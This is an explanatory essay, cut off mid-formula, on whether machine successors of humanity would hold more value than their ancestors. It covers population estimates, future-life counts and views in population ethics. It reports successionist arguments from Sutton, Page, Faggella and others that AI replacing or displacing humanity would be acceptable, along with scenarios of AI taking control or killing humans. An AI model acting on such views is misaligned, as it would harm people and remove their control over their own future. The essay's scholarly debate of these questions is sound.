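# Ancestral civilisations and their machine successors: where the value lies, and whether it favours replacement

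## What is being compared, and who raises the question?

An ancestral civilisation is a biological civilisation that gives rise to a machine superintelligence. A superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Humanity would become an ancestral civilisation by building one, as would any other species, on Earth or elsewhere. A civilisation's successors are the agents who control its resources after it, and may be machines or living things. Some philosophers and AI researchers have suggested that the successors would matter much more than the ancestors because there would be so many more of them. A few have gone on to say that humanity should welcome its replacement.

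The first thing to compare is how long each civilisation lasts. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay in The American Scholar, says *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, with 5,000 years of recorded history, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that "trillions of years lie ahead of us". Even on a more modest assumption, if humans build a superintelligence this century and it spreads to other stars and lives off their energy for ten billion years, the biological period is one part in 50,000 of the whole history. That fraction doesn't account for how many more minds a galaxy could support than a planet. One reason to expect machines rather than people around other stars is that human bodies need oxygen, water and food, which makes even Mars difficult to live on.

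Most of the successors in such a story would be digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, whether or not they are conscious. A digital mind could be a program that engineers wrote from scratch or an upload, which is a working software copy of one person's brain.

Whether the successors would be aligned is a separate question. An AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its makers want, even if it makes mistakes. An unaligned AI might, in principle, do a great deal of good while pursuing its own aims, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has asked when it would.

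Since nobody knows which successor will come about, people who argue over the question usually reason in terms of expected value. They list the possible outcomes, multiply the value *v* of each by its probability *p*, and add up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a civilisation can either stay as it is, with a certain future worth 10 units, or build a machine that has a one in five chance of producing a future worth 1,000 and otherwise leaves nothing behind. Staying has an expected value of 10, while building has an expected value of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, even though it ends in ruin four times out of five. If the value *v* of the machine's future is large enough, building has the higher expected value even when success is quite unlikely, which is why the size of the future matters so much in this debate. But somebody has to assign *v*, and the phrase "the value of a civilisation"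 is ambiguous.

### Three meanings of "the value of a civilisation"

People often use "the value of a civilisation" to mean the total welfare of its members, or how well their lives go for them. In this sense, a civilisation of machines could be worth an immense amount or nothing, depending on whether the machines have lives that can go well or badly.

"Value" can also refer to values in the plural, meaning what the members of a civilisation care about and whether those who come later act on it. A successor might carry on human science and ideas of justice with no human left alive. Another might consist of billions of contented minds doing something that every human who ever lived would have found pointless. Someone who counts only welfare could prefer the second successor, while someone who wants human ideals to continue would call it a loss, however pleasant it was for its inhabitants.

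A civilisation can also be useful as a cause of what follows it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could end up as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a line that The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Its value is wholly instrumental, meaning that it lies only in what the program leads to. Philosophers contrast this with final value, which a thing has for its own sake.

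A species can have terrible welfare and leave none of its values behind, yet be enormously useful as a cause. For example, the members of an imaginary species live short, miserable lives and build a machine that ignores everything they cared about and gives good lives to trillions of digital minds. Anyone who credits those good lives to both the species and the machine's civilisation has counted them twice.

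### Four kinds of replacement

Replacement is an outcome in which the successor exists and the ancestral species does not. If the ancestral species survives and keeps any share of the resources, the outcome is coexistence, no matter who is in charge.

So humans could lose control without dying out. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, describes one route in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. Companies run almost entirely by AI systems outcompete those in which people slow things down, so owners everywhere have a strong incentive to give up control, and ordinary market competition ends human primacy. Ball thinks many people in the technology industry quietly expect this. He leaves open what happens afterwards. The machines might hold humans in high regard and share the wealth, or people might become less and less relevant.

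In *Against Against Handover*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander distinguishes "true successionism" from "handoverism". True successionism, which he calls very bad, is the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or disregard their interests. Handoverism, which he finds plausible, is the view that humans should put their own interests first, and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. His examples include AI soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any commander, and an AI that runs for president. If a handover went as he hopes, humans and AIs would coexist. Handoverism has plenty of opponents, and thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* lists the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among them.

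Where the species does disappear, it can disappear in very different ways.

Violent replacement is the familiar case from fiction. Machines, or people using machines, kill the humans or take away what they need to live.

In voluntary replacement, people stop having children and the last generation dies of old age. Les U. Knight, a teacher and environmentalist, founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in 1991 to encourage people to stop having children for the Earth's sake. Sarah Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"*, describes the movement as half serious and half a surreal work of art. Knight's plan leaves no successor, but it would become replacement if digital minds stayed behind and used what the humans left. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humanity should arrange something of this sort if the artificial beings would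 have better lives.

Gradual transformation involves no more deaths than usual, and perhaps fewer. People add to their bodies and brains, or copy themselves into computers, until nothing biological remains. Altman calls this the "merge". He has said it might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, and that the extreme version is uploading brains to the cloud, which he would love. People disagree about whether anybody has been replaced at the end. The roboticist Hans Moravec holds that a person is a pattern and that the body is only the machinery that runs it: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved." On that view, the species has changed form and everyone is still there. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, the New Atlantis essay that quotes him, rejects this. It argues that if the machine resembles the embodied person at all, the closest comparison may be how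 an adult resembles the baby he can't remember having been. The Nation classes uploaded humans as a new species.

Finally, humans could die out and another biological species, either one that evolves later on Earth or one that already lives elsewhere, could build a superintelligence. That superintelligence would have no human origin, and any values it inherited would not be human.

These differences matter because very different histories can lead to the same long-run state. The same machines could occupy the stars a billion years from now whether they had murdered eight billion people or outlived a last generation that died naturally. Someone who judges only by total value over the whole future will see hardly any difference between these histories, but the difference is enormous to someone who cares about consent or about the people alive at the time.

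### Who has welcomed machine successors

Successionism is the view that it would be good for AI to replace humanity, or that nobody should resist this. The word is recent, but Samuel Butler had already considered machines as the next stage of evolution in his nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon*, where the inhabitants destroy most of their machines to stay human.

Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, made the case in favour in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected a "postbiological" future in which cultural change would push humans aside and their "artificial progeny" would replace them, and he did not regard this as oblivion. His story ends with a supercivilisation that spreads outward from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind". If it met another expanding supercivilisation, he thought the two might negotiate a merger. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox argued similarly in *Beyond Humanity*, presenting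 the end of biological humans as the end of a physical form and not of humanity. The New Atlantis called this group "extinctionists".

The best-known exchange on the subject was an argument between Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, and Elon Musk at Musk's birthday celebration in July 2015. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Page said humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. The term, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from animal ethics, where speciesism means giving a being less weight merely because of its species.

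Accounts of the quarrel differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Musk gave the starkest version under oath in 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* quotes his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". This is Musk's own recollection, and he and Page had stopped speaking years before he testified.

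Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and winner of the Turing Award, argues that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. He set out the argument in four steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things gain resources and power over time.

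That is a forecast, and he grants that it allows for both good and bad outcomes. He welcomes it for other reasons. He told Patel that plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas the makers of a designed intelligence understand it and can therefore change it, and it can design further intelligence in turn. He counts the arrival of designed things as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life. It seems to him that people can choose whether to take pride in AIs as humanity's offspring or be horrified by them. He also said that humans should avoid feeling entitled because they were here first, and that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people.

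Sutton has made versions of the case for several years. In a 2022 keynote, he spoke of understanding intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and said it should be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". For a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with it if the AIs decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton's answer began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

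The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar attitude from evolutionary theory. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of even similar rivals who live alongside them, but indulgent towards even very different descendants. He counts future AIs as descendants in a literal sense. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that an earlier thing causes and that shares its tendencies, whether or not DNA passes them on. A novel that influences other novelists therefore has descendants, as does a pebble that knocks other pebbles along, though the pebble's line soon ends. AIs are now inheriting nearly all the human culture they can, which Hanson thinks makes them unusually worthy of indulgence.

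By the 2020s the idea had a following. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. It calls for building advanced AI as fast as possible and has, in his words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events and interviews about what he calls a "worthy successor". He defines this, in Wired's report on his San Francisco symposium (excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society), as an intelligence so powerful and wise that one would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". Unlike Sutton's forecast, this definition sets a standard that an AI could fail to meet.

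A second symposium followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026). Faggella told the audience that they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions instead. He said consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is currently the torch. He asked whether humans shouldn't let AI carry that flame if it could take it much further and have experiences of bliss and forms of moral value that humans can't imagine.

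The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Some were transhumanists, who hope to preserve a version of humanity through life extension, enhancement and eventually uploading. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher at one of the large AI companies didn't think a merger was necessary. He said the machines had been trained on human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving.

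## How small is the past beside the future?

Anyone who judges humanity's survival "on the cosmic level" relies on the ratio of people who live before a superintelligence to lives that come after it. Demographers have estimated the number of people before. The number of lives after depends on how far a civilisation spreads, how long it lasts and whether its members run on computers.

### Everyone born so far

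The usual estimate of past births comes from the Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation in Washington. Its *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the total since modern humans appeared at about 117 billion. No population data exist for more than 99 per cent of that time, so most of the figure rests on assumptions.

PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and divides history into periods. For each period, it takes rough populations at the start and end, assumes growth at a constant rate, and applies a birth rate. If a population grows at a constant rate from P₀ to P₁ over T years, its growth rate is g = ln(P₁/P₀)/T, and its members live a total of (P₁ − P₀)/g person-years. PRB estimates that the population rose from 5 million in 8000 BCE to 300 million in 1 CE, which makes g about 0.05 per cent a year and the total about 576 billion person-years. At PRB's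 assumed rate of 80 births a year per 1,000 people, that comes to 46 billion births, nearly two-fifths of everyone ever born.

*How many people have ever lived?* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce this result. Its own median estimate is 66 billion, with a 90 per cent range of about 54 to 83 billion. The two estimates differ mainly in their birth rates. In a population that barely grows, births equal deaths, so the yearly birth rate is roughly one divided by life expectancy. PRB assumes a life expectancy of about 10 years for most of human history, and its only example is Iron Age France. The 2026 reconstruction found no scholarly source for a life expectancy that low in any stable population. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 years, and a life expectancy of 24 gives 42 births per 1,000 people a year, about half of PRB's rate.

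The lower estimate is also weak for populations before 10,000 BCE, where it relies on figures that the AI model Claude mostly guessed, although that period adds only about 3 billion births. PRB suspects that its own figure of 117 billion is too low, and at least one entry in its table can't be right. The table gives 2 million people in 50,000 BCE and 5 million in 8000 BCE, with 1.1 billion births in between. At the assumed birth rate, even a constant population of 2 million would have had 6.7 billion births over those 42,000 years.

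The two estimates nearly agree if one counts years lived instead of births. The population figures behind both add up to roughly 2 trillion person-years, because PRB's extra people are mostly infants who died soon after birth. That is equivalent to only 20 billion lives of a century each. The date a superintelligence arrives also matters little, because PRB projects that total births will reach only 121 billion by 2050. A round figure of 10¹¹ (100 billion) is therefore good enough for the ancestors, and probably generous.

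### The future in life-equivalents

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates the number of future lives for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. He counts future minds in life-equivalents, the number of ordinary human lives they amount to, and assumes that this unit will still make moral sense over cosmological timescales. For each of several scenarios, he multiplies how long civilisation lasts by how many lives it can support per century.

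| How far civilisation spreads | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The Earth figure assumes 11 billion people per century for a million years, which is within the usual lifespan of a mammal species. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so for the Solar System Newberry scales the population up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century. He assumes this civilisation lasts 2.5 billion years, halfway to the end of the Sun's main lifetime. For the galaxy, he multiplies by the number of stars, at least 100 billion, and extends the duration to trillions of years. A civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach billions of other galaxies.

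Digital minds raise the total because they could use energy more efficiently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but keeping a human alive takes far more. Newberry supposes that a computer could support a mind on 20 watts, and that 1 per cent of the Sun's output goes to such computers. That would be enough for about 10²³ digital minds at once, roughly ten thousand times the number of biological minds he estimates the Sun could support.

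These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, and some contain errors. Multiplying the Solar System's 10¹⁹ lives per century by 10¹¹ stars gives 10³⁰ for the biological Milky Way, but Newberry writes 10²⁵ and uses that figure in later calculations. Correcting this error would make the estimated future larger.

Newberry leaves the probability of each scenario to his readers, who can enter their own in a model that accompanies the report. His main result is an expected future of about 10³⁰ lives, but he doesn't give the probabilities behind it. He describes this figure as less robust than his Earth-bound minimum of 100 trillion lives.

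*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses Newberry's table to explain why the probabilities matter less than one might expect. The scenarios differ by so many orders of magnitude that the largest one with any probability at all accounts for nearly the whole sum. A 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number of future lives, while a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to it.

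By the same reasoning, 10³⁰ is strangely low as an expected number of future lives. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a Milky Way full of digital minds adds 10³⁹ expected lives. To keep the total down to 10³⁰, one would have to be almost certain that digital minds will never spread between the stars. The figure makes more sense as the number of lives in one possible future, where digital minds use a hundredth of the Sun's energy and no one settles beyond the solar system.

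Newberry also considers an "extremely conservative reader", who gives humanity a one in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and who expects a trillionth of future resources to go to digital minds. He reports that this reader should still expect 10²⁸ future lives, but his inputs don't produce that number. One ten-thousandth of 10²⁷ is 10²³, and the digital minds add only about a thousandth more. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which they regard as a minimum for any reasonable person, is 10²⁴. So the cautious figure should probably be around 10²³ or 10²⁴.

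### Dividing the past by the future

With 10¹¹ ancestors and 10³⁰ future life-equivalents, the ancestors make up 10⁻¹⁹ of the total. If one metre stood for everyone who has lived so far, the future would be about a thousand light-years long. The ancestors' share is 10⁻¹⁷ using Newberry's published cautious figure and 10⁻¹² using the corrected one.

This comparison counts lives. It doesn't measure how good they are or show whether digital minds have any welfare at all. The result is hard to overturn by adjusting the inputs. Even if 10³⁰ is too high by a factor of a billion, the ancestors are still only one part in ten billion. A future confined to Earth would overturn it. If 10¹⁴ people live here over the next million years, the past is about a thousandth of the whole, and if civilisation ends after another 10¹¹ births, the past is half.

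The calculation also has humanity alone in the cosmos. Suppose instead that there are N civilisations, each with A ancestors. A fraction q of the civilisations launch a successor, and each successor holds S life-equivalents. There are then NA ancestors and NqS successor lives, so the ancestors' share is

NA / (NA + NqS) = A / (A + qS)

The number of civilisations, N, is in every term, so it cancels and doesn't affect the ancestors' share of the total. Let A be 10¹¹ for each civilisation's ancestors and S be 10³⁰ for each successor, and suppose that only one civilisation in a million ever launches a successor, so the launch rate q is 10⁻⁶. Then qS is 10²⁴, and the ancestors of all the civilisations, including those that never launch a successor, make up about 10⁻¹³ of the total. With A and S fixed, their share depends only on q, which would have to fall to 10⁻¹⁹ for the ancestors to make up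 half. If q stays at 10⁻⁶ but S is only 10²³, the ancestors' share rises to one in a million.

The cancellation holds for averages. In a cosmos of a thousand civilisations, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none launches anything, in which case only the ancestors ever exist. The 10⁻¹³ figure comes from averaging this likely outcome with a very unlikely one of enormous value, and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give tiny probabilities of vast value. The formula also assumes that successors don't interfere with each other, which seems safe here because a single star could support 10³⁰ life-equivalents.

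### If the risk of extinction never falls

Newberry's larger totals require civilisation to last for billions of years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such totals leave out the risk that civilisation ends sooner. He is criticising the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, but his objection applies equally to estimates of the size of the successors' future.

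Suppose a civilisation supports C lives per century and has the same probability r of going extinct in every century. Its chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. The expected number of future lives is the sum of what it would have in each century, multiplied by the chance that it gets there:

C(1 − r) + C(1 − r)² + C(1 − r)³ + … ≈ C(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, this comes to 4C, so the civilisation can expect the equivalent of four more full centuries, however long the Sun lasts. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent, so Thorstad is arguing against them from their own estimate. His results for biological lives are as follows.

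| How far civilisation spreads | Newberry's figure | 20% risk per century | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

On Earth, a 20 per cent risk leaves 40 billion people to come, so the ancestors would be about three-quarters of all the humans who ever live. If civilisation fills the Solar System, their share falls to about three in a billion. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of these sums. If we use Newberry's 10²³ digital minds per century in the same formula, a 20 per cent risk leaves 4 × 10²³ to come, and the ancestors' share is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

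The ratio looks safe so far, but it depends on an assumption that Thorstad acknowledges is generous. He spreads each population evenly over time, so the Solar System is full from the first century. Settling it would take time, and the risk applies throughout. At 20 per cent per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the Solar System filled up only then, the expected number of biological lives in it would drop from 4 × 10¹⁹ to about 8 billion, fewer than have already lived. Newberry allows that settlement might take hundreds of thousands of years, which would leave practically none of the expected future, digital or biological.

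The objection therefore succeeds if the risk stays high for a very long time. The usual reply is what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He doubts it, and it is certainly demanding, since even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million per century. But nobody knows that the risk will stay high, and even a small chance that it won't has a large effect on the expected value. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that Thorstad's bleakest case is right, and gives 1 per cent to a lasting future of 10³⁰ lives, should still expect 10²⁸ lives.

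It also matters who goes extinct. Thorstad models every catastrophe as human extinction. But if a superintelligence kills all the humans and goes on to settle the galaxy, the number of successors does not fall. For this ratio, the only risks that matter are those that end the successors too.

Thorstad also objects that the number of lives a place could support does not determine how many children people will choose to have there. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most developed countries. He cites the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. On that projection, about four-fifths of all humans have already been born. This is a good reason to doubt the biological column in Newberry's table, but a much weaker reason to doubt the digital one because, as Thorstad points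 out, a digital population could be programmed to want to expand. If he is right, falling birth rates make machines a larger part of the future.

### Counting animals

The count of ancestors so far includes only humans. If other animals count too, the past is far larger. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ land arthropods, give or take a factor of two. Arthropods include insects, spiders and mites. More than 95 per cent of those in the soil are mites and springtails, which are tiny and aren't strictly insects. That leaves at most about 5 × 10¹⁷ others.

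The oldest fossils that researchers have taken for insects are up to 400 million years old, though according to *The presumed oldest flying insect* most of them are problematic. *Morphology of the Devonian mandibulate arthropod Rhyniognatha* (Long, Edgecombe and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the best known one with a laser microscope and found no sign of the robust jaw joint that had led others to place it among the winged insects. If insects were 100 million years younger, the total below would fall by a quarter, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty that comes from assuming their numbers have always been what they are today.

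On that assumption, 10¹⁹ arthropods over 400 million years make 4 × 10²⁷ animal-years, or about 2 × 10²⁶ without the mites and springtails. Comparing these with the future requires converting life-equivalents into years, at about a hundred years each. Newberry's published cautious figure of 10²⁸ lives becomes 10³⁰ years, and the corrected 10²³ becomes 10²⁵.

Before any weighting, arthropods have together lived less than 0.5% as many years as the published cautious estimate gives for the future, but 400 times as many as the corrected estimate gives. Insects and the other larger arthropods alone have lived 20 times as many years as the corrected estimate.

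Few people would count a year of a mite's life the same as a year of a person's. One reason is that the mite may not be sentient, meaning it may feel nothing. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives ants an average 30 per cent chance of being sentient, black soldier flies 29 per cent and silkworms 8 per cent. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 3 to 58 per cent for ants. The list does not include mites or springtails, so giving every arthropod 30 per cent is probably generous. A sentient insect may also feel much less than a human does. There is no agreed way to measure this, but we can illustrate the effect by supposing that a year of insect experience counts for a hundredth of a human year.

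| | Animal-years | Weighted by 30% chance of sentience | Also counted at one hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land arthropods | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Without mites and springtails | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²³ |

Weighting for sentience alone changes the comparison little. With both weights, the arthropod past is about equal to the corrected cautious future of 10²⁵ years, or about 6 per cent of it without the mites and springtails. The arthropod past remains negligible compared with the headline future of 10³⁰ lives, or 10³² years.

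Animals matter more in a cosmos of many civilisations. If one civilisation in a million launches a successor, the average is 10²⁶ successor-years per civilisation. Each civilisation presumably evolved on a planet with animals. If each planet had as many arthropods as Earth, the animals would outnumber the successors by 40 to 1 before weighting, and would still be about a tenth of the total after both weights. Planets with animals but no civilisation would raise the animals' share further. The relevant launch rate would then be the fraction of planets with life that produce a successor, which could be much lower than one in a million. Successors might also keep or simulate animals, which would add to the successors' side of the comparison.

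### Simulated ancestors and the puzzle of being early

A digital successor could also create lives that resemble those of its ancestors. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment. The simulated person reacts to virtual hunger and weather just as the original would. A successor curious about its origins might simulate a whole town this way, or all of human history.

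A machine successor could easily rerun its ancestors' lives. Rerunning every human life so far would take about 10¹¹ life-equivalents, so a future of 10³⁰ life-equivalents has room for 10¹⁹ reruns of them all. If the successor spent a billionth of its resources on this, it would create 10²¹ ancestor-like lives, ten billion for each original. The original ancestors would still be 10⁻¹⁹ of the total, because only those who lived before the superintelligence count as originals. But human-like lives would no longer be nearly all in the past, and someone who values ordinary human lives in particular might find that most of them take place inside the machines.

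Simulations also bear on how early the ratio places everyone alive today. If all the people who will ever exist were lined up by date of birth, we would be in the first 10⁻¹⁹ of the queue. The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry attributes to the physicist Brandon Carter, is that the queue is probably much shorter, because a person picked at random has only a 10 per cent chance of being in the first tenth of it and a far smaller chance of being as near the front as the ratio places us.

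One of Newberry's replies is that any given person is more likely to exist if more people exist in total, and on some views of probability this exactly cancels the Doomsday effect. Another is that the argument is only a starting point for someone with no other evidence, and we do have other evidence, such as the output of the Sun. He also points out that, taken literally, the argument makes the expected number of people infinite rather than small. It implies that a total ten times larger is ten times less likely, so each tenfold step adds the same amount to the expected number, and there is no last step.

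Our position would also be less surprising if the future contained many ancestor simulations. Most people who believed they were living before the first superintelligence would be wrong, because they would be running on its computers. Seeming to be early would then be common, but nobody could tell from the world around them whether they were ancestors or successors.

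## Does a larger future mean that most value lies in the successors?

If 10¹¹ people live before a superintelligence and 10³⁰ life-equivalents come after it, it is tempting to conclude straight away that nearly all the value comes after. But these are numbers of lives, and it takes four premises to turn them into a claim about value:

1. Successors can have welfare.
2. A successor's welfare counts as much as the same amount of an ancestor's.
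3. The value of a history is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it.
4. The average successor has positive welfare.

Anyone who accepts all four must accept that most of the value belongs to the successors, even if their average welfare is barely positive. If the average successor had a ten-billionth of the average ancestor's welfare, the successors' total welfare would still be a billion times the ancestors' total.

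Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

| View | What it holds | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | An outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare | None, though 4 may be false |
| Average view | An outcome is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives | 3 |
| Person-affecting view | An outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway | 3 |
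| Bounded view | More welfare is always better, but total value can never pass a certain limit | 3 |
| Non-aggregative view | Benefits to different people don't add up to one larger benefit | 3 |
| Negative utilitarianism | Only suffering counts | 3 |
| Time discounting | Later welfare counts for less because it is later | 2 |
| Biological view of consciousness | Computers can't be conscious, and nothing unconscious has welfare | 1, for digital minds |

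### The case for adding up

The fullest defence of adding up welfare across time is the case for strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. The main text is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give a shorter version in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They suppose that humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving for the billion years that Earth remains habitable, with ten billion people in each century, which gives 10¹⁴ expected future people.

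They also make the moral claim that all consequences matter, whenever they happen. Suppose you could spare either one person from torture in ten years or two people from it in a century, and nothing else depended on the choice. They think you clearly should help the two. Economists discount future money because they expect people to be richer later, and an extra pound does less for someone who is already rich. Joy and sadness don't lose value in this way.

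This claim matters a great deal. If each year's delay reduced the value of a life by 1 per cent, a life 10,000 years from now would count for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a life today. All 10³⁰ successors living then would together count for far less than one person today.

The torture example is about when people live, but the second premise is also about what they are. One could extend the reasoning by arguing that if pain is bad because of how it feels, it shouldn't matter whether it occurs in a brain or a computer, just as it doesn't matter in which century it occurs. This is plausible, but it is a further step. Someone who feels a special loyalty to humans could agree that dates don't matter and still reject this step.

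Strong longtermism also requires, unlike the argument about successors, that people today can predictably change the far future. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown around a windy putting green until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is one such hole. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence could halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. With 10¹⁴ people at stake, that would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If nothing we did could affect the far future, the asteroid defence would be a waste of money, but that would not change where the value lies.

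The total view, which adds up the value of every life, has a well-known problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, the total view ranks some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living higher. Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, described such lives in an interview with 80,000 Hours (published by Qureshi and Wiblin, recorded 3 December 2025). He imagined people who go through life in a stupor, feeling more or less nothing, and now and then hear a slightly pleasant jingle. If there are enough of them, the total view ranks their world above a utopia.

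A machine civilisation could well consist of vast numbers of barely good lives. On the total view, 10³⁰ programs that occasionally feel mild pleasure would outweigh all of human history. Someone who thinks this absurd can hold that a certain number of excellent lives is better than any number of barely good ones. Mogensen suggests that autonomy, meaning or knowledge of deep truths might set the best human lives apart in this way. On that view, most value would lie in the successors only if enough of them had excellent lives.

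### Averages, absent people and ceilings

On the average view, the value of a history is the average welfare of everyone in it. Let A ancestors have average welfare *a*, and S successors have average welfare *s*. The overall average is

(A*a* + S*s*) / (A + S) = *s* + (*a* − *s*) × A/(A + S)

With 10¹¹ ancestors and 10³⁰ successors, ancestors make up about 10⁻¹⁹ of the combined population. If ancestors average 10 and successors average 5, the overall average exceeds 5 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so it depends almost entirely on the successors.

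But on the average view, this doesn't make it good that the successors exist. The average is 10 before they arrive and 5 afterwards, so they halve the value of history, even though every one of them may have a good life. On the total view, the same successors multiply it by 5 × 10¹⁸. Once the future is far larger than the past, its size also has little effect on the average, so 10²⁰ successors and 10³⁰ successors give practically the same result.

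The usual objection to the average view is that it implies adding miserable lives can be an improvement. If everyone so far has been tortured, with welfare of −100, adding people whose milder torture leaves them at −50 raises the average. The average view also becomes more like the total view in a crowded universe. If N other beings exist elsewhere with average welfare *m*, then adding *n* beings with welfare *w* changes the average by *n*(*w* − *m*)/(N + *n*). When N is much larger than *n*, this change is nearly proportional to *n*, so doubling the number of successors nearly doubles it. Whether the successors raise or lower the average depends on whether their welfare is above or below that of the other beings, who may live in galaxies we will never observe.

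People with person-affecting views care, as Greaves and colleagues put it, "about making lives good but not about making good lives". On these views, a future of 10³⁰ happy machines would contain an enormous amount of welfare, but if the machines were never created, nobody would be deprived of it. Once the successors are certain to exist, however, the welfare of all 10³⁰ counts like anyone else's.

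Greaves and MacAskill use this last point to argue that one can be a strong longtermist without thinking it good to add people. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, describes their alternative, which is to raise the expected welfare of a large future population, given that there will be one. But most of what we do now would also change who those people are. One AI policy might lead to a trillion contented minds, and another to a trillion different, happier minds. Nobody would be better off under the second policy than they would have been under the first. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A strict person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer the happier trillion, which most people find very hard to believe.

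Many people hold a version known as the Asymmetry, on which it is wrong to create miserable lives but there is no requirement to create happy ones. This makes a large future look dangerous, because if just one in a billion of the 10³⁰ successors had a life not worth living, 10²¹ bad lives would count against the future and nothing would count in its favour.

A bounded view allows welfare to add up, but limits the value of the total. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) writes it as

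V = *f*(W)

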